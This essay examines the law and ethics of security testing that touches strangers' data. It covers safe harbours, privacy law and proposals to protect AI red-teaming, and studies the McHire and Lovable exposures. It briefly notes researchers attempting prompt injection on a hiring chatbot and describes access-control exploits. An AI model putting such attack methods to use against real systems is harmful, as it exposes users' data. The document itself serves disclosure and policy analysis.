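A company can promise not to sue testers, or it can go further and authorise the testing. Because the crime is access without permission, testing may still be illegal if the company only promises not to sue, but there may be no crime if it authorises the test and has the authority to do so. The Justice Department will not charge someone with unauthorised access if a person entitled to permit the access has done so. OpenAI's authorisation is therefore more useful to a tester than Anthropic's narrower promise.

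A company can authorize testing only on what it controls. Suppose a tester in London finds a flaw in an American company's AI agent and uses it to open a German customer's document, which the agent has stored with an outside cloud host. The American company can waive its own claims, but the customer can still sue or complain to a data-protection regulator, the host can enforce its own terms, and British prosecutors can apply British law. If the tester had used an invented document in a second account, no customer could complain, though the host's terms would still apply.

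GitHub's bug bounty has a sensible rule for reports that affect other companies. GitHub may pass on the substance of a report only after telling the researcher and getting the other company to commit to taking no legal action against them. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. This protects the researcher from a company that first learns of the test through GitHub, but not from one that finds the test in its own logs.

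A safe harbour also depends on who decides whether the tester acted in good faith. HackerOne advises companies not to decide this alone. It recommends that a company and a researcher who disagree look to common practice in security research, and that the company not withdraw protection retroactively without clear evidence of bad faith. Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, still keeps the decision for itself.

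### Duties that come with personal data

Someone who sees another person's data may acquire duties under privacy law, even if they meant no harm. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a security failure that leads to unauthorised access to personal data is a breach, whatever the motive of the person who gained access. The company must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. If a tester opens even one stranger's medical chat, the company may therefore have to investigate the tester as well as the flaw.

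HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation may help a company distinguish research from a reportable breach under some privacy laws, but acknowledges that the law is uncertain. The suggestion is most convincing when the tester used only test accounts, because then the test exposed no customer's data.

The reporter may also have duties. A researcher who saves a screenshot of a stranger's record, or forwards it to a journalist, is handling personal data. The GDPR generally requires them to have a lawful reason for doing so, store the data securely, and delete it once it is no longer needed. This is another reason to describe the record instead of copying it.

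### Portugal and the United Kingdom

Portugal protects good-faith security researchers by statute, while Britain has promised to but has not yet done so. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), Decree-Law 125/2025 exempts good-faith security work from punishment if it meets certain conditions. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They must not take harmful actions, such as installing malware or flooding a service with traffic. They must respect the integrity of any data they come across and delete it within 10 days of the flaw being fixed.

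The Portuguese law allows for cases where researchers have to work without explicit permission, or go further than they intended for a legitimate purpose. It could therefore protect someone who accidentally opens a stranger's record while testing an access check. It would offer a weaker defence to someone who went on to browse, since browsing does little to help find the vulnerability. The 10-day limit gives the vendor time to examine the evidence, whereas OpenAI tells testers to delete copies of other people's data at once.

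An intrusion into the Duke of Edinburgh's account led to Britain's hacking law. Raywood's *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* recounts how Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold got into BT's Prestel information service in the mid-1980s and opened the Duke's message box. Prosecutors charged them under a forgery law, but the courts found that it did not fit, and the two men went free. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Good intentions do not make the access authorised. A court later convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security practitioner, under the Act.

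In December 2025 the British government promised a statutory defence for researchers. The following February, MPs tabled amendments to a cyber security bill that proposed reviews of the Computer Misuse Act, but withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May 2026 the government announced plans to amend the Act.

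People briefed on the planned defence told The Record that it would be very narrow (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). It would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before they could confirm that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and about 300 people, roughly 0.4% of the profession, held that accreditation. Researchers would have to do the tests personally, and the plans did not address tests by AI agents. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

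A duty to stop at the first sign of a flaw would protect other people's data, but it would rule out even a minimal proof. The Record's sources said that system owners routinely want proof before they act. British researchers therefore have to rely on the company's permission, which makes published disclosure programmes particularly important to them. If OpenAI has authorised a tester to attack two of the tester's own accounts, the tester shouldn't need a statutory defence.

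The main US protection for researchers against hacking charges is a policy that defendants can't enforce. CyberUp, which campaigns for reform of the British Act, is therefore generous in listing the United States among the countries that already protect researchers by law. Even Portugal's statute offers limited help to someone testing a service used around the world, because it binds only Portuguese authorities.

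### Proposals to protect AI research

Much AI research does not involve other people's accounts. A researcher who tries to get a model to produce racist text can work alone in one account and still break the company's terms of service. The best-known proposals for AI safe harbours deal mainly with this problem.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) asked AI companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed established disclosure practices. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator produced plagiarised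 images. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process for suspensions at only three of the seven companies they examined.

When Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal, existing safe harbours covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but mostly left out jailbreaks and harmful output. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous, and they wanted someone other than the company to make the final decision on whether researchers had acted in good faith.

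They acknowledged that companies would have trouble telling researchers from attackers. They proposed that universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching is a good way to identify people, but it is little help in judging a particular test, because even a respected academic can open the wrong account.

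*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) comprehensively protected outside evaluation. The brief also said that company policies often discouraged such evaluation.

The following month, 34 researchers, lawyers and security specialists published a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues). It recommended standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI developers, and safe harbours for evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of the plan by Longpre and Appel, proposed that companies refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the rules of engagement. That would improve on a promise that depends on the company's own judgement, because the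 company would have to point to something the researcher did.

The plan also includes a coordination centre that would send each report to all the affected developers, hosts and agencies. It could help with flaws that several models share, and with agents connected to other companies' services. But it would handle flaws after someone had found them, so it would not give researchers permission to test.

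HackerOne (2026) turned part of this into standard wording in January. Companies that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, agree not to take legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if third parties make claims over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

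HackerOne named no adopters when it announced its safe harbour for AI research. Its older safe harbour for traditional security research is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. A badge on a company's HackerOne page shows whether it has opted in. Some companies still don't protect testers from suspension. Google, for example, warns testers in its general rules that it may disable their accounts.

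Adopting the AI safe harbour does not change which systems a company allows people to test. None of these proposals permits a tester to enter a customer's account, though some would reduce the company's power to punish an honest mistake.

### The case for entering a stranger's account

*The Menlo Report* (2012), published by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts older ethical principles for medical and behavioural research to computer security. Under its principles, researchers should respect people's choices, weigh benefits against harms, share burdens fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. The privacy group EPIC (2012) objected that non-binding principles are unenforceable and give people few rights, and urged the department to follow privacy law instead. The complaint about enforcement is fair, but the Justice Department's policy also relies on judgements about harm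 and good faith, so the law doesn't remove the need for ethical reasoning.

The principles can conflict, and Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) explain in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* why careful people may then disagree. People who reason from consequences compare the total benefits and harms of each choice, while those who reason from rights ask whether the choice violates a duty to anyone, even if most people would gain.

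In one hypothetical case, criminals steal job applications from a company that uses AI to match people with employers, then post the applications online. Researchers have a copy and want to use it to find out whether the system is biased, but many applicants have asked for all copies to be deleted. A consequentialist would favour the study because far more future applicants would benefit than past applicants would suffer. Someone reasoning from rights would consider it impermissible because the researchers would be using the past applicants merely as a means to help others.

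A similar argument from consequences can justify entering a stranger's account. Suppose a flaw exposes 100,000 accounts, and there is a 1% chance each week that an attacker will find it and copy everything. The company takes three weeks to fix the flaw if the tester proves it with test accounts, but only one week if the tester uses a customer's account. The faster fix lowers the chance of theft from about 2.97% to 1%, so intruding on one customer spares about 1,970 people on average.

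These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument has some merit and that it depends heavily on the intrusion getting the flaw fixed sooner. If a clearer report or a call from an outside coordinator would also get it fixed in a week, the intrusion protects no additional people. The number of people at risk is the same in both cases, so a tester can't justify an intrusion simply by pointing out that a flaw is serious.

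The argument therefore depends on vendors ignoring weaker proof. Some do, and Shreateh had good reason to think Facebook was one of them by the time he posted on Zuckerberg's page. Kohno and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that would ignore a private report and go to court to block publication, so telling it first would leave its users exposed and the researchers silenced. This is a strong reason to consider a route that does not depend on the vendor's cooperation, but it is no reason to open a customer's account, because the customer did not ignore the report.

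### The case against

The account holder has not agreed to the test. They may have told a chatbot about an illness or a divorce, and the tester's job in security does little to lessen the intrusion of reading it. Asking for consent is also difficult. In the case of the stolen job applications, Kohno and colleagues point out that contacting the applicants for consent would itself mean using the stolen data. Similarly, a tester who finds a customer's email address through a flaw and writes to ask for consent is already using the exposed data.

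Entering someone else's account is also harder to defend than studying the stolen applications. That data was already exposed, and the researchers had no substitute for it. A tester who enters the account causes the exposure, and could often open a second account in a few minutes and test on that instead.

Researchers can overlook people who are not the direct target of their work. Kohno and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers submitted flawed code to open-source projects to test whether the projects were vulnerable to such an attack. Both the open-source and research communities considered the experiment unethical, and the researchers withdrew their paper. They and their university's ethics board had failed to recognise that the experiment involved human subjects.

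A company also can't tell from its logs what a visitor intended. A tester and a thief may send the same request, and both may later say they were doing research. The company has to investigate either way, and it can't be sure that the tester kept no copy of the data. British officials were reportedly worried that a broad defence would give attackers legal cover. The concern is reasonable, although industry groups told The Record that countries with more permissive rules had reported no difficulty prosecuting criminals. Test accounts registered in advance largely avoid the problem, because the company can see who owns both accounts.

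A tester's decision to open an unknown account should be judged by what they could have known beforehand, even if they looked at only one record and it turned out to be harmless. They can't tell in advance whether the account contains a shopping list or a psychiatric history. Another of Kohno and colleagues' scenarios concerns researchers who knew that scanning the internet might crash some machines but went ahead to improve their chances of publication. The scan happened to crash nothing, but that doesn't make the original decision any better.

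### Three questions about a particular test

The arguments on both sides are easier to assess in a particular case by asking three questions:

- Was the access necessary to establish something the vendor needed to know?
- Was there a safer way to prove it?
- Did anyone tell the account's owner?

Access is necessary only if an important claim would remain unproved without it. Shreateh's post on Zuckerberg's page fails this test because his earlier post on Goodin's page had already proved the flaw.

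Vendors may have to provide a safer way to prove a flaw, especially when staff accounts are at risk. In 2026, Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account to prove a flaw, and it could not have demonstrated as much with two ordinary customer accounts. Testers have much less excuse for entering a real staff account if the company offers them a dummy one.

An account owner who is told before a test can refuse it. Notice afterwards does not make up for the lack of consent, but it lets the owner change a password or warn other people whose details were in the account. The company should usually give this notice, because it already has the owner's contact details and can check what the tester saw. The tester should report exactly which account they entered, when, and what they opened, even if they lose the reward by admitting it.

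Kohno and colleagues warn researchers against using ethical frameworks to justify decisions they have already made. A tester should therefore answer the ethical questions before sending the request, and accept that the answers may require leaving part of the flaw's impact unproved.

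## McHire, 2025: a few applicants' records opened as proof

In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry opened several strangers' chats with a hiring bot to prove a flaw in McHire, a recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. The bot, Olivia, asks applicants for their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. Paradox.ai, which built Olivia, had not given the researchers permission to test anything but thanked them afterwards.

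### From a guessed password to a stranger's chat

Carroll described the test in *Would you like an IDOR with that*. He and Curry had seen complaints on Reddit that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They applied for a job at their local McDonald's, took the personality test and then got stuck waiting for a person to review the application. They tried prompt injection, but Olivia seemed limited to preset replies.

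They moved on to the restaurant owners' login page, which had a smaller link for Paradox.ai's staff. They followed it and entered "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose listed employees all worked for Paradox.ai. Carroll was pleased to see how the system worked but found it "annoying" that they still hadn't shown any risk to real data.

They then applied for a job at one of the test restaurants and viewed the application from the restaurant's side. Their browser fetched it using an ID number, about 64,185,742. When they tried a lower number, the server sent them another McDonald's applicant's record, including the applicant's name, contact details, progress through the application, and a token that would let someone log in to McHire as that applicant.

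Security specialists call this kind of access-control flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory with Australian and other US agencies, had warned developers about such flaws.

### Seven records or five

Carroll doesn't say how many records they opened. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update*, dated 9 July 2025, put the number at seven. Five contained the names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of candidates in the United States, and two contained no personal information. McDonald's said the researchers had viewed only five records, according to Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*.

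The two figures are consistent if McDonald's counted only the records with personal details. Both probably come from Paradox.ai's logs, and nobody outside the companies has confirmed them.

### What "64 million" rests on

Carroll wrote that the flaws exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. SC Media's *McDonald’s ‘McHire’ chatbot records accessed via ‘123456’ password* explains that the researchers estimated this from the number on their own test application. If McHire numbered its records in order from 1, a new record numbered 64,185,742 would mean it had created about 64 million.

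That is the number of records, and the number of people could be much lower. Someone who applied to three restaurants might have three record numbers, and an abandoned chat might have a number but no name. Paradox.ai may also have deleted some records, or used a single sequence for McDonald's and its other clients. It said that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. If so, fewer than about 32 million contained personal information, which could still be a very large exposure.

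Five of the seven records had personal details, but seven records are too few to show whether most records did. If half of all records had them, a random sample of seven would include at least five such records about 23% of the time (29 of 128 equally likely combinations). A standard 95% interval for the share with personal details runs from 29% to 96%, or from about 19 million to 62 million records. That interval assumes the researchers picked the seven records at random, which they probably didn't.

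Estimating the share to within about three percentage points would take roughly 1,000 records and would probably expose hundreds of strangers. Paradox.ai could presumably get the exact figure by querying its own database.

Checking records across a range of identifiers can give better evidence of scale than a single number does. KrebsOnSecurity (2019), a security news site, reported a similar flaw at the title insurer First American, where changing the number in a document link brought up other people's property records. The lowest available number, 75, led to a transaction from 2003. The dates became more recent as the numbers rose, and First American's site returned documents with numbers above 885 million. This showed that the numbers ran roughly in order and that old documents were still exposed, but finding that out meant opening more strangers' documents.

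Carroll told Wired that he and Curry had access to "virtually every application that's ever been made to McDonald's", according to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*. He may be right, but neither he nor Paradox.ai has published the dates of the seven records the researchers checked, so outsiders can't tell whether any were old.

### Exposed records and opened records

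A flaw can expose far more records than anyone is known to have opened. First American said an outside investigation had found only 32 consumers whose private information was probably accessed without permission (KrebsOnSecurity, 2021), though more than 800 million records had been exposed since 2013. The company could not determine whether anyone had opened records before June 2018, so the count of 32 left out most of that period.

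Paradox.ai said that only the researchers had viewed candidates' information. Based on its records, it was confident that no other outsider had used the test restaurant's login, which had been unused since 2019 until the researchers logged in. But Carroll wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the numbering flaw. If that is right, a restaurant manager could have done so with an ordinary login. To rule this out, Paradox.ai would have needed to search the requests from every account, and its statement doesn't mention such a search.

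Criminals may also have had other ways into McHire. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that malware stole hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's personal device in late June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large companies. Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords still worked. There is no evidence that anyone used them to reach McHire, but the theft makes a check of one dormant login less reassuring.

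### What each step proved

Guessing the password proved that an outsider could enter one of Paradox.ai's own accounts. If Carroll and Curry had stopped there, the company might have closed the account and never noticed the numbering flaw, which its penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) had missed. That gave them a good reason to keep looking, although they had no permission.

Before the researchers opened anyone else's record, the number on their own test application, above 64 million, indicated roughly how many records McHire held. That number alone could not show that McHire numbered its records in order, but they could have tested this by submitting a second application a few minutes later and checking whether its number was slightly higher.

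Trying a lower number proved that the server didn't check whose record it was sending. Carroll writes that personal details appeared immediately, so the first stranger's record was probably enough to establish the flaw. According to SC Media, the records came from different restaurants, which showed that the problem affected more than one. Two records would have been enough to show that, so the researchers had much less reason to open the rest.

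### Whether their own applications would have been enough

By the time they found the flaw, Carroll and Curry had applied for two jobs, one at a real restaurant and one at the test restaurant. The test restaurant's login should not have given them access to their application to the real one. If they had been able to open that application with it, they would have proved the flaw using only their own data, as in the two-account method. Two applications to the test restaurant would have proved nothing, because they were allowed to open both with that login.

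But they needed the number of their first application, which they may not have known. Carroll says the applicants' side of the site had "no interesting APIs" (the interfaces through which a browser requests data), so it may never have shown them the number.

Guessing the record number would have exposed more people than the researchers did. If the numbering began in 2019, when Paradox.ai set up the test account, McHire had added an average of about 20 records a minute since then. At that rate, two applications made an hour apart would have had about 1,200 others between them.

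In an earlier case, Curry avoided using a stranger's data by testing on the cars of people who had agreed. *Hacking Subaru* describes how he and Shubham Shah got into a staff website for Subaru's connected cars in November 2024. They did this by taking over an employee's account, so the test still involved a serious intrusion. But the site let them search for a car by its owner's name or licence plate. They looked up the car of Curry's mother, who had agreed to let him try to hack it, and then remotely unlocked a friend's car with her permission. In McHire, a volunteer would have been useful only if somebody knew the volunteer's application number.

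The researchers could have reported the password and their suspicion about the numbers, and asked Paradox.ai to test it on their first application. Its staff could have looked up that application's number and tried to open it from the test restaurant's login. A suspicion is easier to dismiss than a record, especially when the report has no obvious recipient. Still, the researchers would have lost little by reporting first, and they would have learned whether anyone was willing to check.

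A successful test on their own application would have left several things uncertain:

- whether the flaw reached every restaurant and the oldest applications;
- how many records contained personal information;
- whether an ordinary restaurant login could exploit it, or only an administrator's.

Opening strangers' records did little to resolve these doubts. It gave some evidence that several restaurants were affected, but the researchers were still using the same administrator's login. Paradox.ai's engineers could resolve all three doubts from the code and the database without opening any more chats. On necessity and the availability of safer proof, opening the first stranger's record is reasonably defensible, but opening the others is much harder to defend.

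### The fix and the missing contact

Carroll and Curry reported the problems to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June. McDonald's asked for technical details 38 minutes later. By 7:31 p.m. the password no longer worked. The researchers asked for an update at 9:44 p.m. the next day, and Paradox.ai confirmed at 10:18 p.m. that it had resolved the issues.

Paradox.ai said it had fixed both problems within a few hours, and McDonald's said the fix came on the day of the report. Both statements fit Carroll's timeline if Paradox.ai finished the work on 30 June but did not tell the researchers until they asked.

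Neither McDonald's nor Paradox.ai had a public contact for reporting flaws, so the researchers emailed "random people". Carroll complained that Paradox.ai just used its security page to tell visitors not to worry about security. Another researcher who found flaws in McDonald's systems in 2025 discovered that the company had published a security.txt file and removed it two months later. That researcher phoned headquarters and gave the names of security employees they had found on LinkedIn, according to Tom's Hardware.

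In its July statement, Paradox.ai published an email address for its security team and said it was launching a bug bounty. The Fox News contributor Knutsson reported that the bounty had launched, but Communications of the ACM reported in 2025 that none of the promised initiatives was under way. Workday, which sells personnel software, completed its purchase of Paradox.ai on 1 October (Workday, 2025), so anyone who now finds a flaw in Olivia should also look for Workday's reporting rules.

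### Whether anyone told the applicants

Paradox.ai addressed its statement to its clients and said it had been in frequent contact with the affected client. Neither that statement nor the one McDonald's gave to the press mentions anyone notifying the five applicants. US state breach-notification laws mainly cover more sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers, so they may not have required notice.

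Someone should have told the applicants anyway. Two strangers had downloaded their details, and neither Carroll nor Paradox.ai has said publicly whether the researchers deleted the copies. Paradox.ai had email addresses for all five applicants. Tony Smales of the consultancy ThinOps told Communications of the ACM that McDonald's was the data controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. If so, McDonald's probably should have written to the applicants, with Paradox.ai's help.

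### Credit for opening only a few

The researchers entered what Paradox.ai called a test account, but they neither owned it nor had permission to use it, and even an easily guessed password is a barrier. They had no published rules to rely on, and so no safe harbour. They depended on the companies' goodwill, which Paradox.ai showed by thanking them "for responsibly disclosing the issue".

The researchers' restraint helped their reputation. A Claremont Graduate University case study (2025) listed "limiting their access to only seven records" first among the ways they had demonstrated ethical hacking. Knutsson credited both the researchers and the vendor's quick response with keeping the exposure small. If they had downloaded thousands of records, they would have found it much harder to persuade anyone that they meant well.

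Some companies' rules would not have allowed opening even one applicant's record. Contextual AI's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, for example, does not authorize testers to access data that they don't own or otherwise have permission to access. That rule suits a company that offers test accounts, but Paradox.ai gave outsiders no test accounts and no contact from whom to request them.

McDonald's also benefited from the researchers' restraint. It said the incident had a limited effect because Carroll and Curry had viewed only five records. But they had chosen to stop at five, and a thief with the same login could have kept going. If a company judges a flaw's severity by the number of records a careful tester opened, the next tester has a reason to open more.

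## Lovable, 2026: valid reports closed, then proof from a real user's project

Lovable, a Swedish service that builds apps from written instructions, had a reporting programme on HackerOne, whereas Carroll and Curry could not find anyone to report the McHire flaw to. In early 2026, several researchers used the programme to report that strangers could read Lovable users' projects. HackerOne's reviewers closed the reports without passing them on. Lovable fixed the problem on 20 April, after a researcher publicly demonstrated it on a real nonprofit's project.

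### How strangers came to read public projects

A Lovable user describes an app in a chat, and an AI model writes the code. When the service launched in November 2024, marking a project "public" made all of it visible, including the code and the chat, so that newcomers could learn from each other. Projects on the free plan were public by default, and only paying users could make projects private. But many users thought "public" meant only that people could visit the finished app, according to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026).

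Lovable says that in March 2025 it stopped other users from reading the chats and code of public projects through its API, and that in November it made all new projects private by default. In February 2026, while reorganising its permissions system, it accidentally undid the March change. From 3 February to 20 April, any logged-in user with the link to a public project could potentially read its source code and chat history. Private projects were not affected.

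This was an access-control flaw like McHire's, but a Lovable project marked "public" looked as if its owner had agreed to let strangers read its chats. McHire's applicants had clearly given no such permission.

### Two chronologies

Lovable dates the first report to 22 February, 19 days after the exposure began and 57 days before the fix. It says several researchers reported the problem, but none of their reports reached its security team. The documents it had given HackerOne still described visible chats as intended behavior.

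The researcher who went public, known on X as weezerOSINT, dates their report to 3 March, 48 days before the public post. Screenshots confirm that date, according to Xakep's *В Lovable нашли баг, дающий доступ к чужим чатам* (2026). weezerOSINT called the report the first on HackerOne but may not have known about an earlier one, since reports start out private.

The two sides also disagree about what happened next. In posts quoted by The Stack (2026), weezerOSINT wrote that Lovable marked the March report as triaged, then added ownership checks for new projects and left the old ones exposed. Lovable said that its security team never saw the report and that new projects had been private by default for months.

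Press accounts disagree about which report was marked as a duplicate. Breached.company (2026) says the March report itself was marked as a duplicate and as "informative", whereas The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026) says Lovable closed a follow-up report as a duplicate. If someone did mark the March report as triaged, they presumably accepted it as valid at first, which Lovable's account doesn't mention. HackerOne's record would show who changed the report's status and when, but HackerOne declined to comment during its own review.

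### The demonstration on 20 April

weezerOSINT opened a free account and needed only five requests to reach another user's profile, public projects and source code. The project in the demonstration was an administration panel for Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit, which its developer had edited ten days earlier.

The code contained credentials for the nonprofit's database. According to Glitchwire (2026) and Breached.company, weezerOSINT used them to query the live database, which returned the names, job titles and LinkedIn profiles of real people, including speakers from Accenture Denmark and Copenhagen Business School. The Next Web adds that the records included customer numbers from the payment company Stripe.

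Reading the code and the chat was enough to prove Lovable's flaw. Querying the database showed that the credentials worked, but the data belonged to the nonprofit, and Lovable had no obvious authority to let anyone else read it. The version of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* then in force told researchers to make a good-faith effort not to access other users' data.

weezerOSINT could have shown the same sequence with a public project of their own, connected to their own database of invented people. That would not have shown that real customers left working credentials in their code. But Lovable stores the code and could have searched it for credentials without logging in to anyone's database.

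The chat may also have revealed less than the post suggested. *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) reports weezerOSINT's claim that the chat included people's emails, names and dates of birth. Breached.company describes a conversation about the structure of database tables that held such details, which could show that a table had a "date of birth" column without showing anyone's date of birth.

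None of these accounts mentions weezerOSINT asking the nonprofit for permission or warning it. If nobody warned it, the nonprofit had no chance to change its credentials before the post appeared. By 6 p.m. in London the post had more than half a million views.

### Lovable's changing statements

A few hours after the post, Lovable said in its first statement, "We did not suffer a data breach." It blamed unclear documentation and said that chats were no longer visible. It called the visibility of public projects' code "intentional behavior".

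That evening Lovable said it had accidentally reopened the chats in February and that HackerOne's reviewers had closed the reports because they thought the behaviour was intended. It added that "pointing to documentation issues alone was not enough", according to CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*.

On 22 April Lovable called its first response dismissive and accepted responsibility for the outdated documents. It thanked the researchers, who had "reported it through the proper channels" and "were let down by our process". It was making nearly all public projects private and having its own security team review all the reports again.

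The company also changed its position on the code. On 20 April it said that visible code had always been part of the design. Two days later it said that it had deliberately closed access in 2025 and that the February error had reopened it. An outside reviewer's mistake is easier to understand when Lovable's own staff got this wrong with half a million people watching.

Lovable says it shipped a fix within two hours of the public report. In its statements that day, it mentioned closing access only to the chats, so the code may have stayed exposed for longer. Its denial of a breach was premature, because on 22 April it was still checking which projects strangers had viewed.

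### Why a correct proof was not enough

HackerOne defines a vulnerability as a bug that allows an action "in violation of an expressed security policy". A reviewer who followed a report's steps would have seen a stranger's chat, then read in Lovable's documents that public chats were supposed to be visible. The reviewer could therefore reproduce the result every time and still not be persuaded that anything was wrong.

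According to Breached.company, the March report's title called the flaw "Broken Object Level Authorization", the technical term for this kind of access-control flaw, and warned of "unauthorized access" to users' data and code. Calling the access "unauthorized" presupposed that it wasn't allowed, which the reviewer's documents contradicted.

HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* tells reporters to describe the expected and actual behaviour. For a flaw like this, the reporter needs evidence of what the company has promised its users. A useful report might have said: "Since March 2025, Lovable has blocked other users from reading the chats of public projects. Today my second account can read a chat in my first." The reporter could support the first sentence with a help page, a release note or an earlier test in which the same request failed.

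There may be no such evidence if the public help pages are as outdated as the reviewers' documents. The reporter can then ask the reviewer to put a specific question to the company, such as whether it wants every customer to be able to read a database password that another customer has pasted into a chat. An engineer at Lovable could probably have answered that question quickly.

HackerOne's reviewers had a reasonable defence for closing the reports. Companies hire them partly to close reports about features that work as designed, and they have to rely on each company to explain its design. But several researchers had independently reported the same supposedly intended behaviour, which suggested that users did not expect it.

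Closing later reports as duplicates can hide that pattern, because it repeats the first reviewer's mistake each time. GitLab, a developer software company, has a better rule in its *HackerOne Process*. If a new report shows that staff wrongly closed an earlier one, they reopen the original and also pay the new reporter. A company could go further and have its own engineers look at any "intended" behaviour that three people have reported.

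Lovable now plans to update the reviewers' documents whenever a product change affects access to user data. By Lovable's own dates, the documents had been out of date since March 2025. This did no harm before the February error, because nobody could reproduce the behaviour the documents described until then.

### Old projects that a new account cannot imitate

weezerOSINT's evidence for a partial fix came from two projects by the same developer. The server refused access to one created in April 2026 but returned the full source code of an older one. weezerOSINT concluded that Lovable had protected new projects and abandoned the old ones.

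The comparison, as The Stack quotes it, doesn't say whether each project was public or private. If the new one was private by default and the old one was public, Lovable's explanation predicts the same result. The two explanations differ only for the other two kinds of project:

| Project | If age decided access | If the visibility setting decided access |
|---|---|---|
| New and private | Blocked | Blocked |
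| New and public | Blocked | Readable |
| Old and private | Readable | Blocked |
| Old and public | Readable | Readable |

A tester with two new accounts could have checked the second row by making a project public in one account and trying to read it from the other. Users outside the enterprise plan could apparently still make projects public. If the second account could read the project, age alone could not have explained the difference, and the tester would also have proved the flaw without exposing anyone.

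If it had been blocked, the tester would have needed a project created in 2025 to go further, and could not have made one in 2026. New accounts also could not reproduce what made the exposure so serious. A tester who marks a new project "public" has chosen to share it, which seems to support the reviewer's view that nothing is wrong. But someone who built an app on the free plan in early 2025 had no private option and may never have thought about the setting.

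Researchers can partly prepare for this by opening accounts on services they expect to test and leaving them unchanged for a year or two. A company could also provide dummy accounts with old settings and data. Lovable could have checked old projects much more easily than any outsider, since its staff could have tried the same request on an old project of their own, but its security team would first have had to see a report.

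### What weezerOSINT could have tried before publishing

An appeal through HackerOne was probably the best option. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* covers disputes about duplicates and decisions that conflict with industry standards, if the report closed less than three months ago. A request triggers an email asking the company's own security team to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. That email might have been enough, because Lovable's team apparently did not know the reports existed.

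Appeals are open only to researchers with a positive "signal", HackerOne's score for the quality of their past reports. A newcomer whose only report was wrongly closed might not qualify. It is unclear from the coverage whether weezerOSINT qualified or asked for mediation.

Contacting Lovable directly was less promising. Lovable's *Reporting security issues* lists an email address, but anyone who writes to it receives instructions for submitting a report. HackerOne tells researchers not to contact a company's staff outside its platform. Other companies also send disputes back to HackerOne, as GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells its support staff to do.

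Others had tried contacting Lovable directly about insecure apps built with its service. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival company Replit, publicly alerted Lovable's chief executive to an app that exposed about 500 users' email addresses. According to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), Palmer said Lovable told him there was no issue. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported an app that exposed 18,697 user records, and Lovable's support staff closed his ticket without replying, The Next Web reported. Even so, a short message asking an engineer to look at a particular HackerOne report would have taken little effort and revealed no details of the flaw.

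An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC could have asked Lovable whether strangers were meant to read these chats. The dispute alone was reason enough to involve one, according to CERT/CC's usual advice. A coordinator can't force a company to act, but the company is less likely to mistake a coordinator's question for a customer's complaint.

weezerOSINT could also have looked for someone with an old project who would agree to the test. Bubble's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, from another app-building service, allows testing on accounts whose holders have given explicit permission. The Danish nonprofit could have agreed to let weezerOSINT read its code and chat, and changed its credentials before the post appeared. It could not have consented on behalf of the speakers in its database, so the test should still have stopped before the query.

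If all this had failed, weezerOSINT could have published a redacted demonstration. A recording of one test account reading another's chat would have shown the flaw, and a description of the old project could have left out the names of the nonprofit and the people in its database. The real names probably made the post more alarming and may have helped it spread. But Lovable could check the flaw on its own within minutes, so it did not need the names to know what to fix.

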